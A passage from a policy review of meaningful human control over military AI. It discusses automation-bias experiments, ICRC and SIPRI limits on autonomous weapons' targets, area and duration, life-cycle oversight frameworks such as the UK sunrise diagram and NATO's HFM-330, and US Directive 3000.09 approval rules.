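The two results may be compatible. Extra time helps if a person can use it to check something, such as a second sensor or the plans of friendly forces, but a few more seconds looking at the same screen may help very little.

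### Responsibility and the moral crumple zone

Salatino and colleagues also measured how responsible people felt. Their 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels decided whether to launch drone attacks, with either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision, and rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating was 75 without AI support and 69 with it. Ratings were also slightly lower with the 4-second limit. In the same team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), working with an AI again reduced the responsibility participants reported.

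These drops are small, but they matter because other people may still put all the blame on the operator. Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An inquiry that blamed only the Patriot crew, for instance, would have missed the faulty classification and the training that taught the crew to trust it.

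The way people describe an accident can change who gets blamed. Petersen and Almor, in a study summarised by Lo Bue and colleagues, compared phrases such as "Dr. AI advised" with descriptions of AI as a tool that someone used. The wording changed whom readers held responsible, especially readers with little experience of such systems.

Advice can also influence judgments that have no single right answer, such as how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months and then faced a dilemma of this kind. After advice to minimise total deaths, 48% changed their answer, with almost no difference between the robot and the human. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. Commanders face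 a similar choice when they assess proportionality, so a tool that presents only one side could affect a legal judgment that formally remains theirs.

### Explanations and enforced reflection

Explaining an AI's recommendations can increase blind trust, even though explanations are a common remedy for it. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

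In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for NATO's STO, Chiou and Lee likewise argue that more information alone will not secure meaningful control. Too much can tire people and tempt them to leave the decision to the machine. Chiou and Lee want designers to consider "responsivity", a system's ability to anticipate what its user needs and respond usefully, but their tool for measuring it is still in development.

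Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. These measures reduced overtrust in a study of planning healthy meals. But Holbrook and colleagues' own results are a reason for caution, because participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

### When people and machines do better together

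AI support can also make people more accurate. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, AI support would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases. Students gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so for them the AI would need to be right in more than about 42% of cases. Even if average accuracy improves, the remaining errors may be strikes on civilians, so armed forces also need to know which mistakes people fail to catch.

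Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that an American corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed 20 people, while the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000. This reduction in staff is a strong reason to adopt such software, but the comparison does not measure how many wrong recommendations the 20 people would catch, and a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

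### From the laboratory to operations

None of these experiments reproduces a real targeting process, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble one. Most participants were civilians or cadets who worked alone, and nobody died if they were wrong. In several studies the advice was wrong about half the time, which would be a very bad record for a system in service.

Real operations have safeguards that the experiments left out. Schraagen writes in *Bounded Autonomy* that choosing targets can involve hundreds of people over months, which gives them many chances to catch an error. But he also warns that AI demonstrated and tested in peacetime may not be robust enough for war. Operators in war may also be exhausted and face an enemy trying to deceive their sensors. The experiments therefore can't show how often a real unit would make errors, but they can identify conditions in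 which supervision is likely to fail.

Operators may also rely too much on a system because of their commanders' decisions. Early reports on Lavender, software that Israel has used to suggest suspected fighters as targets, described operators with only seconds to review each name. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this description is probably wrong and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. If commanders order staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, training operators to resist automation bias will not solve the problem.

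### What the frameworks ask of supervisors

The frameworks broadly agree that the people in charge must understand the system, and some now name automation bias as a risk. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI says states should train personnel to understand a system's limits and so "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A May 2025 draft from the CCW's expert group calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Neither passage mentions the opposite error of rejecting good advice.

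The frameworks differ more in which safeguards they emphasise, and the evidence for these varies.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Other information to check the advice against | Promising but indirect; wrong labels did little harm when people could see the object | UK directive JSP 936 |
| Training | Promising; cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the cause is unproven | Political Declaration; HFM-330's draft requirements |
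| More time | Mixed; probably depends on whether there is something to check | Article 36; HFM-330's draft requirements |
| Explanations | Weak; they can make wrong advice more persuasive | NATO's principles; UK policy |
| A way to stop or refuse | Necessary, but not enough if nobody sees a reason to use it | NATO's principles; Article 36 |
| Thinking before seeing the advice | Mixed; it helped in a civilian task, but an initial answer did not protect people in the drone simulations | None of these frameworks |

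None of the frameworks sets a measurable test of whether a person's control is real. HFM-330's draft requirements come closest, but their pass marks are still blank. JSP 936 calls for teams to understand how much an AI influences its operator's decisions, but sets no limit on that influence.

Agreeing on a pass mark would be difficult. Lo Bue and colleagues summarise a study by van Diggelen and colleagues in which experts in military operations, philosophy and engineering disagreed about how much initiative a system should have. But armed forces could begin measuring before they settle that question. Testers could put known errors into realistic cases and count how many wrong recommendations a crew accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. They need both counts because a crew that rejected every recommendation would accept no wrong ones but would be useless.

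## Limits on targets, places and duration

If supervisors often miss a machine's errors, it makes sense to give the machine fewer opportunities to make them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report from SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), takes this approach. It focuses more on limiting a weapon's targets, area and duration of operation than on the wording of human control.

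The user of any autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Unlike a soldier with a rifle, who chooses both the target and the moment to fire, the user only activates the weapon. Something in its surroundings, such as a heat pattern or a radar signal, later triggers the strike. Boulanin and colleagues describe this as a distance in time, space and understanding between a person's decision and its consequences. In their view, control has to reduce the uncertainty or compensate for it.

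The experts they brought together in Stockholm in June 2019 disagreed about the long term. Some thought better technology could eventually overcome these problems and reduce the control users need. Others thought the law requires human judgment in each attack, however sophisticated the weapon. But both groups agreed that users currently need to control the weapon's settings and environment, and to exercise control through their interaction with the machine.

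How much a user must foresee depends on when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues argue that it begins at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) takes the same view and counts each engagement of a target as a separate attack. A commander who activates a weapon for an hour must therefore be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make in that hour would be lawful. Article 36 wanted a new human judgment before each attack. The ICRC's reading lets a commander judge several attacks at once, but this is realistic only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

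### Limits on the weapon

Designers and users can restrict a weapon's target types, its area and time of operation, and the number and type of munitions it can deliver. They can also mark schools and hospitals as places it must not strike.

The type of target matters most for the law. Some objects are military objectives by nature, such as warships, radars, tanks and incoming missiles. Others become lawful targets only through their use, location or purpose, such as a hotel that temporarily houses troops. Limiting a weapon to warships reduces the risk that a target's legal status changes between activation and strike, because a warship will almost certainly still be a military objective an hour later. Limiting it to one model of truck reduces that risk much less. A truck that carried soldiers in the morning may carry a family in the afternoon, and the sensor would detect the same truck in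 both cases.

Limits on time and area reduce the chance that the situation changes after activation, but they work poorly in places where the situation changes within minutes. A munition that flies over a busy street for only five minutes may still be there when a bus arrives.

A self-deactivation mechanism disables a weapon that leaves its area, runs past its time limit or malfunctions. In 1907, states applied the same idea to certain sea mines, which had to become harmless once their users lost control of them. But such a mechanism does not prevent an attack on a target that stops being lawful before the time limit. The ICRC argues that the mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions.

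### Limits on the surroundings

Users can also choose an area without civilians, or keep civilians out of the area where they use the weapon. They can do this by declaring and enforcing an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, or by using fences, warning signs or announcements on land. These measures reduce the risk that the weapon misidentifies a civilian object as a target, or hits a real target while civilians are nearby.

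Barriers and warnings are hardest to use in towns, where people live among possible targets and move around constantly. An enemy may also interfere with them. They failed most clearly with landmines. Armies fenced off minefields and put up signs, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that this did not protect civilians effectively. In 1997 states agreed a treaty that banned anti-personnel mines.

Judgment is needed even in a well-guarded area. A fishing boat that strays into an exclusion zone is still a civilian boat, and an area without civilians may contain wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects.

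### Live supervision

Supervision is meant to catch unforeseen changes. Boulanin and colleagues think the law seems to require supervision except in the most static and predictable situations.

Besides jamming and automation bias, slow communication links and boredom can cause supervision to fail. A command may take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes to arrive. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, the commander in charge asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

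Extra staff can help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee a group of uncrewed vehicles:

People needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. This would remove much of the appeal of swarms, which armed forces want partly because swarms need so few operators.

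### Combining the measures

Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three measures, because each fails in different circumstances, and expect the mix to depend on the weapon, the environment and the user. If the enemy is likely to jam the link, the user should rely more on narrow target types and a fail-safe. If missiles arrive too fast for a person to assess, stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to make up for weak supervision.

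Such limits can only partly make up for a lack of live supervision. Boulanin and colleagues think that a weapon aimed at objects might be acceptable without live supervision in some narrow circumstances. A weapon aimed at people would probably always need it, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and no setting chosen in advance can allow for that.

The report proposes no figures and warns that writing technical detail into international rules could be counterproductive. Leaving out figures is reasonable for a report that covers everything from sea mines to drones, but it means a commander can't use the report to tell whether two hours is too long.

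### The ICRC's restrictions

In May 2021, the ICRC drew on this analysis to recommend a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict all others. Its current position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), revises the proposed restrictions.

| Subject | 2021 position | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limits on types, "such as" allowing only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
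| Duration, area and scale | Limits on all three | Limits on all three, including the number of engagements |
| Situation | Limits, "such as" allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same as far as feasible; otherwise the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself |

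The ICRC now requires the limits on targets and places that it gave only as examples in 2021, but it also now accepts that live control will sometimes be impossible. A self-destruct mechanism is a poor substitute for a person who can recognise a mistake, so this concession is reasonable only if the limits on targets and places apply in practice.

In the background paper to its 2021 position, the ICRC (2021) links duration, area and scale because a longer operation, a larger area and more strikes each make it more likely that circumstances will change and the user's original assessment will no longer hold. Users may also fail to notice the change, or be unable to intervene in time.

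Other frameworks are less specific. NATO's reliability principle calls for well-defined use cases but doesn't mention place or duration, and Britain lets both depend on context. US Directive 3000.09 refers to time and area, and the draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) lists almost the same limits as the ICRC. None of them gives a maximum time, area or number of strikes. The ICRC's restrictions remain proposals, since a CCW conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

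Weapons treaties can set numerical limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions from its ban if they meet other conditions, including that each submunition can detect and engage a single target. An inspector can count submunitions in a warehouse, but a ten-minute time limit may be only a software setting, which is much harder for another government to check.

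### An illustration: one munition over the sea and over a town

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until it finds a target, and then dives into it.

A commander sends a munition over 25 square kilometres of open sea for ten minutes, with a target profile for one class of enemy warship. Radar shows no other vessel in the area or within 10 km of it. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers about 6 km in ten minutes, so no civilian ship at that speed can arrive before the munition deactivates. The commander doesn't know the exact moment of the strike but can foresee almost everything the munition might hit. If it stayed active for six hours, the same civilian ship could arrive from more than 220 km away, and the initial radar picture would be of little use.

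The commander then sends the same munition over 25 square kilometres of a town for six hours, with a profile for an army truck. Suppose that its sensor examines 2,000 civilian trucks in that time and wrongly matches one in every 1,000. If no real target appears first, the chance that it attacks a civilian truck is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The next table shows the town mission with one feature changed at a time, followed by the sea mission for comparison. It assumes steady traffic and independent errors.

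| Mission | Civilian vehicles or vessels examined | Wrong matches | Chance of attacking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town, six hours, army truck | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 86% |
| Half the area | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Ten minutes instead of six hours | 56 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Tank instead of army truck | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Open sea, ten minutes, warship | None | Not applicable | Close to zero |

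Halving the area helps much less here than shortening the flight or choosing a more distinctive target, because 1,000 trucks still give the sensor many chances to make a mistake.

The percentages measure only mistaken identity. If soldiers borrow a truck in the morning and return it at noon, the munition may match it correctly in the afternoon and still strike a civilian object. The tank profile avoids most of that problem, but a tank may be parked beside a school. To judge proportionality in advance, the commander would have to foresee who might be near any tank in the town during the next six hours.

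Under the ICRC's current restrictions, the town mission would be unacceptable even against tanks, because civilians are present. The sea mission could be acceptable if someone supervised the munition or, where supervision was not feasible, if the munition could destroy itself. Some ethical concern would remain, because a warship has a crew.

### How the limits relate to the six dimensions

Boardman and Butcher's six dimensions from the NATO research describe what a person can understand and do, while the SIPRI and ICRC measures mostly describe the weapon and where it is used. Both include limits set in advance as a form of control.

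Boulanin and colleagues also consider the user's abilities and understanding when they choose a combination of measures. They ask how several people should divide control, a question the six dimensions leave out. One operator might steer the weapon while another handles targeting, and each could assume the other is watching for civilians.

The two approaches complement each other because the limits determine how difficult the person's task is. A commander can realistically understand the situation over the empty sea and predict what the munition will do there, but no amount of training would let anyone predict six hours of traffic in the town. Limits alone don't make a commander well informed, though. Even on a short flight over the sea, a commander who doesn't know that the munition's target profile also matches a coastguard ship does not understand the weapon.

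Limits can partly replace the ability to intervene, as they do for a ship's automatic defences, but someone still needs enough understanding to choose them. Planners could therefore use the six dimensions to test a proposed set of limits. If the commander could not predict the weapon's behaviour over six hours, planners could try one hour, then ten minutes.

### The cost to military effectiveness

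The military objection to fixed limits is that they remove much of the reason for having autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's 2021 paper, supporters value these weapons because they are fast, resist jamming, can block an area without soldiers and can be operated in large numbers by a small staff. A time limit could be easy to exploit, because an enemy that knows a munition deactivates after ten minutes can switch off its radar for eleven. A rule against use near civilians would also exclude most towns, where much fighting takes place.

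The ICRC replies that armed forces already accept such limits. In 2021, it found that most autonomous weapons operated in autonomous mode only for short periods and away from civilians, and that people supervised almost all of them. Armed forces had their own reasons for these restrictions, including the safety of friendly troops. Boulanin and colleagues add that an intelligent enemy can trick a weapon that nobody is watching, so limits can sometimes make a weapon more effective.

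This is good evidence that limits suit the defensive systems that make up much of current practice, but weaker evidence that they suit offensive weapons. Practice may also already be changing. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes a UN panel on loitering munitions in Libya in 2020, which were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators. The panel's wording leaves unclear whether these munitions or remotely operated drones carried out the attacks it describes. The ICRC now warns that armed forces are loosening the constraints on where they use autonomous weapons and on what they target with them.

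Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could follow the law better than people do. The ICRC considers this the wrong comparison, because people use autonomous weapons too. It would instead compare people who choose their specific targets with people who leave that choice to a sensor. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't show which approach would harm fewer civilians in a particular battle.

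A stronger reply is that the limits restrict only autonomy, so troops in the town could still use a weapon for which a person selects the target. The ICRC argues that the law may already require this if such a weapon is available and would reduce the harm to civilians. Jamming complicates this because it can disable remote control. A homing munition needs no communications link if a person has already chosen its target, but it cannot search for a target that nobody has found yet. In that case the restriction puts armed forces at a military disadvantage, which the ICRC thinks they should accept to protect civilians.

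Letting commanders set the time and area for each mission would reduce that disadvantage, but the limits would then be set by the people under the most pressure to extend them.

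## Control spread over the life of a system

A commander who sets limits on a munition can choose only from the settings its designers built in. The commander has poor options if the software cannot mark out a town, and poor information if nobody tested the sensor in rain. Many frameworks therefore treat human control as the combined work of everyone who shapes a system, from the officials who order it to the analysts who review its use.

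A drone that searches for enemy radars may fly without a live link to anyone, but people settle most of what it can do at other stages of its life. Officials decide that the armed forces may buy it, and engineers decide which signals it will treat as a target. Testers find out how often it mistakes an airport's radar for a military one. Instructors teach crews about this weakness, and planners keep the drone away from airports. After a mission, analysts compare its strikes with what the planners expected and send the engineers a list of faults.

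Spreading control over the life of a system is most attractive where live supervision is weakest, such as when an enemy jams the link or a missile arrives too fast for anyone to react. Boardman and McNeish point out that a system may also be too complex, or produce too much information, for a person to follow even over a perfect link. In these cases, more depends on decisions that people made earlier.

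Few governments dispute that human control should extend over the life of a system. In 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed guiding principles under which human responsibility extends across a weapon's life cycle, and Britain's 2022 policy calls for human involvement throughout it. Governments disagree about whether good work at the early stages can replace a human decision about a particular attack.

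### Britain's "sunrise" diagram and Australia's system of control

Britain set out its version in *The human role in autonomous warfare*, an expert paper it submitted to the CCW in 2020. The paper includes a three-layer figure that specialists nickname the "sunrise" diagram. As Boardman and McNeish describe it, the inner layer divides a weapon's life into six stages, including target selection. The middle layer gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer layer shows wider influences such as regulation and standards.

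The diagram marks "touchpoints" where people either exert control or make it possible for someone else to do so. For example, an operator who aborts an attack exerts control, and the instructor who taught the operator to recognise a false alarm made that control possible. A ministry can use the diagram to find everyone who contributes, but can't use it to decide how many touchpoints a weapon needs or whether excellent testing can make up for a missing abort command.

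Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* (2020) pointed out that the expert paper came with a warning not to read it as a formal statement of British policy. But the Ministry of Defence (2021) soon defended the same approach in its own name. It wrote in a letter that the CCW should examine how people and machines interact "from development right through to end use", and that states should exchange good practice for each part of the cycle. In the same letter, the ministry opposed any treaty that would hamper legitimate technology. For Britain, the life cycle was therefore also a way to put existing principles into practice without new law.

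Australia had presented its "system of control" to the CCW a year earlier. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* quotes the Australian paper, which describes a system that "incrementally builds upon itself" as armed forces embed controls in their processes and equipment. Later controls therefore depend on earlier ones. If testers try a weapon only in the desert, the instructors, planners and commanders who rely on their results may all misjudge how it behaves in a forest.

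The Australian system has nine stages, beginning with the strategic priorities a government sets, according to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). Its main advantage is that it allows for different legal questions at different stages. Lawyers can assess whether a weapon is lawful at all before it is bought, but they cannot assess whether striking a particular bridge is proportionate until someone proposes it. Opinio Juris compares this with the Australian forces' six-step targeting process, which builds the rules on attacks into the planning of each attack.

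Separating the legal questions also shows a limit of early control. A weapon may pass every check before it enters service and still be used in an unlawful attack, because those checks cover a different legal question. The British diagram is consistent with this point but shows it less clearly.

### Three layers and three periods

The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, classifies control by kind and by when people exercise it. It has a technical layer for engineering, a socio-technical layer for the people who use the system, and a governance layer for law, policy and command. Verdiesen and colleagues adapted the layers from a model of cyberspace and divided each into the periods before, during and after deployment.

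Boardman and McNeish think this may be the most comprehensive scheme in the research literature. They fill its nine cells with examples, some of which appear below.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Humanitarian law, national AI policy, weapons review | Rules of engagement, legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of the policy, information for civil society |
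| Socio-technical | Training, division of tasks between people and software | Monitoring of compliance, records of who is responsible | Analysis of incidents, reports of failures and misuse |
| Technical | Testing, checks on training data | Limits for each mission, monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Retraining with data from operations |

Gaps are easier to find in the grid than in a single line of stages. For example, a unit's rules of engagement might forbid using a weapon within two kilometres of a hospital. The governance cell for that period is then filled, but if the weapon's software cannot store an exclusion zone, the technical cell below it is empty. Compliance then depends on an operator remembering the rule and having time to act.

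The layers are not specific to weapons, so the grid also suits decision-support systems, which most weapons frameworks leave out. For a tool that recommends targets, the socio-technical row could include training analysts to question its suggestions, recording who approved each one, and later checking how many approvals were mistakes. Boardman and McNeish say the grid also works at several scales. On a single six-hour patrol, "before" could mean the briefing and "after" could mean the debrief.

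The third column covers the period after an attack, which terms such as "human in the loop" leave out. A review at this stage can improve only later attacks, and only if its findings reach someone who can change the weapon, the training or the rules.

### The STO's life cycle

HFM-330, the STO task group, drew up its own life cycle from the national approaches of its members. Law, policy, doctrine, organisational culture and the operational environment influence every stage. The stages themselves are:

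1. Design and development.
2. Testing and evaluation.
3. Training, rehearsal and mission planning.
4. Mission execution.
5. Debrief.

Boardman and McNeish expect the design stage to have the greatest effect on the human role, because that is when engineers divide tasks between people and software. They want project teams to treat the loss of appropriate human involvement as a risk in itself, and to review the division of tasks regularly as the design changes. Testers should then judge whether the human role suits every intended use, as well as whether the software meets its specification.

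The debrief covers how people use the system in practice. Personnel need a way to report misuse, ethical concerns or a loss of control. Reporting is particularly important after engineers retrain a model or a unit takes the system to a new environment, because earlier test results may no longer apply.

The stages can also repeat during an operation. If an enemy starts using a new decoy, engineers may update a classifier overnight and test it in the field the next morning. The crews then have a better classifier, but they trained with the old one. Boardman and McNeish accept that reassessing human control this quickly will be difficult and list it among the problems that need more research.

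They also cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello, who argues that control over design is more stringent than control during use because it does not depend on operators understanding the system well enough to know when to intervene. The experiments on supervision support his doubts about operators. But strong control at one stage is a poor reason to weaken it at another. Designers also make mistakes, often about places and enemies they have never seen, and the Patriot accidents of 2003 involved failures by both the equipment and its crews.

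### The final report of HFM-330

The group's final report, which NATO published in December 2025, classifies control by when people exercise it, who exercises it, and what they control. One person or several can exercise control, in real time or beforehand, and directly or indirectly. The usual terms "in, on or out of the loop" mainly describe when people exercise control and barely cover how several people share it.

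The group treats human control as part of a system of people, organisations and technology, so nobody could certify it by inspecting the software alone. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the report identifies 17 potential methods for ensuring control, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. These methods belong to different stages and professions, and the group stresses that no universal solution exists. It recommends a human-centred design process that involves stakeholders from the start.

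The group hopes the methods will lead to further research on practical solutions throughout a system's life. This modest aim is appropriate because a list of possible methods doesn't show which ones work or how many a system needs. For instance, the West Point experiment provides promising but inconclusive evidence for training individual users.

### The bow-tie model

HFM-330 uses a "holistic bow-tie" model to show how the methods relate to each other. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), six of whom belonged to the task group, explain it most fully in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. They borrowed the shape from safety engineers in the chemical industry, who draw a hazardous event as the knot of a bow tie, with the causes on the left and the measures that limit the damage on the right.

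In the military version, the knot is a critical situation, such as an officer deciding whether to shoot down an aircraft on the advice of an AI system. Larger layers surround the officer and the machine: other connected systems, the organisation, society and finally the global environment. In this example, the left side of the organisational layer might show the officer's training and the rules of engagement, and the right side the inquiry after a mistake.

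Flemisch and colleagues let an analyst enlarge one layer to study it but never remove the others completely because, they argue, small events and large systems affect each other. Their example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs and other factors caused a collapse too fast for people to manage.

Something similar could happen with weapons. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system separately and lose control of the combination. For example, the designers of a surveillance drone might assume that an analyst will check every sighting before anyone fires, while the designers of the artillery system that receives the sightings might assume that an analyst already has. Each system could pass its own tests even though nobody would check the sightings when the two were used together.

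The bow tie could help a team find this kind of gap before an accident, but it is less useful for deciding whether control is sufficient. Flemisch and colleagues describe it as a rough mind map of causes, not an exact timeline, and say its value has to be shown by using it. Two teams could draw the same weapon differently, and their drawings would give them no measurements to compare.

### Versions from outside government

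The AutoPractices project published its *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency* in January 2026. The toolkit argues that routine uses of AI affect how far military personnel can exercise their agency. It therefore recommends "bottom-up" governance that begins with what people in technical, military, legal and political roles do in their daily work. The Australian system begins instead with government priorities.

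Studying daily work can reveal practices that a diagram of official stages would miss. Analysts on a busy shift might, for instance, start to accept every recommendation above a certain score, although no manual requires it. But habits can be bad as well as good. Bode's account of air defence suggests that routine practice gradually lowered the standard of human control, so someone still has to decide which practices should become the norm.

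The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain is an expert body that the Dutch government initiated in 2023. In its 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, the commission says it wants developers and armed forces to build in legal and ethical responsibility from the beginning and maintain it throughout the life cycle. Its method is similar to that of the STO researchers, although neither the commission nor the toolkit can bind a government.

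### Who controls a given attack?

In a November 2020 letter to the British defence secretary, which Article 36 published and co-signed, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accepted that human involvement matters throughout a weapon's life. But it feared that the British view could focus too much on early research and development. It asked for more attention to "actual, specific battlefield decisions", with positive obligations to control where and for how long forces use a weapon and to specify its targets.

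Flemisch and colleagues distinguish control from influence, which helps to explain this concern. In their terms, a person controls a situation only if they have enough influence to keep it developing the way they prefer. Spreading the work over a system's life cycle can give many people some influence but nobody enough for control.

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat guarding a harbour fires on a fishing boat. The engineers had trained its software on few images of wooden hulls, and the testers had worked only in clear weather. A planner drew the patrol zone too wide, the operator lost the link, and a reviewer had dismissed a similar near miss a month earlier. Any of the five could have prevented the attack, but none chose it, and each can truthfully blame the others. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands.

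*It Takes a Village* (2020), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explored the British position through interviews with experts from several organisations about a mock parliamentary inquiry into a civilian death involving an autonomous weapon. The experts' ideas about accountability sometimes complemented each other and sometimes conflicted. Interviews about an imaginary case can't show how a real inquiry would end, but they suggest that existing procedures leave room for disagreement about who should be held accountable. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) observe in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that AI can make responsibility even harder to assign, because an opaque system may obscure what each person contributed.

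Defenders of the life-cycle approach can reply that several imperfect checks are safer than one. Imagine that each of the five people in the harbour example would miss a certain type of error 40% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is:

0.4⁵ ≈ 1%

An operator working alone would miss 40% of these errors. Extra checks add less protection if they share a weakness. If the engineers, testers and planner all rely on the same unrepresentative images, they will tend to miss the same errors and count as roughly one check instead of three. The share of errors that get past every check then rises to about 6% (0.4³). This is a good argument for having many independent checks, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the errors that get through.

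A philosophical reply is that people can be responsible for an outcome they could no longer prevent when it happened. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a driver who is too drunk to avoid a crash but is still to blame, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Similarly, an official who fields a weapon despite a known fault may share responsibility for a later accident.

The comparison works well for a ship's captain who switches the guns to automatic and knows what is likely to happen in the next hour. It works much less well for a programmer, because the driver made both decisions within one evening, while a programmer may not know that a commander will send the weapon into a town six years later.

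Flemisch and colleagues argue that prior control becomes less predictable as more time passes and situations become more complex, until most of the people concerned would no longer call it effective or meaningful. One remedy, which they attribute to Horowitz and Scharre, is to confine the weapon to a certain area and treat that as an informed human decision. Flemisch and colleagues doubt that this would be enough if the law required meaningful control.

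They suggest using the traditional military distinction between strategic, operational and tactical decisions, which differ in how far they reach and how directly people control the result. Rules of engagement written months earlier are a form of control, but a distant one. The distinction lets a government count its early work as control without treating it as equal to a decision made on the day. It does not settle when a weapon may operate without tactical control, which Article 36 and its critics dispute.

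In its reply to the campaign, the British Ministry of Defence offered general reassurance, repeating that people would always control the operation of British weapons and that none would be able to attack without this control. The life cycle it described extended to end use, so it did not exclude the battlefield. But the letter did not mention limits on location, duration or targets, or give any of the examples of good practice the campaign had requested.

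Better records could answer part of the objection. The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework's examples include dividing up responsibility for a system's effects and recording who holds it. A record made before an attack is more useful than an argument afterwards about who was responsible, but it could also be used to blame whoever is most convenient. Flemisch and colleagues would hold people accountable only if they had enough ability, authority and freedom to control the situation. For the harbour patrol, the planner could be named as responsible for attacks inside the zone. The planner would then need to see the test results for wooden hulls before drawing the zone, and have the power to cancel the patrol.

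## Approval, testing and enforcement

People who are accountable for a weapon's mistakes need some power to keep it out of service. Frameworks provide this power by requiring named people to see certain evidence and sign an approval before forces may build or use a system. The American procedure in Directive 3000.09 is among the most detailed any government has published. Britain, NATO and Japan have looser arrangements that also cover software that is not part of a weapon.

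### Which American weapons need senior approval

The directive adds a senior review to the normal process for buying weapons, but only for some autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense text first leaves out several kinds of equipment altogether, including cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and mines. For the rest, a weapon avoids the senior review if it fits any of these descriptions:

1. It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode.
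2. It defends a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against attacks that arrive very fast or in large numbers. An operator must supervise it, and it may select only objects as targets.
3. It defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again with a supervisor and only against objects.
4. It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's radio.
5. An earlier senior approval already covers it.

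The first exemption depends on what counts as an operator-selected target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank is too general. A munition sent to destroy six tanks that an officer has seen crossing a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous. If the officer sends the same munition to find any tank of that model, it is autonomous and needs the review. This distinction is sensible because nobody has seen the targets in the second case. Because the same munition could be used either way, the directive also requires commanders to get approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

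Exempting weapons that attack only objects can still endanger people, because many objects have people inside. A Patriot battery that defends a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The third exemption is wider because it doesn't require the incoming attack to be fast or large. A supervised gun on a robot boat could apparently fire at an approaching crewed vessel even if no senior official had reviewed the gun.

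Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and a design that allows human judgment. The department's purchasing rules must also require a written record of why a weapon is exempt.

### Who signs, and on what evidence

A weapon that does need the review goes through it twice, and three officials must approve it each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
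| Human judgment | The design makes appropriate levels of judgment possible | Training, controls and doctrine have demonstrably made it possible |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
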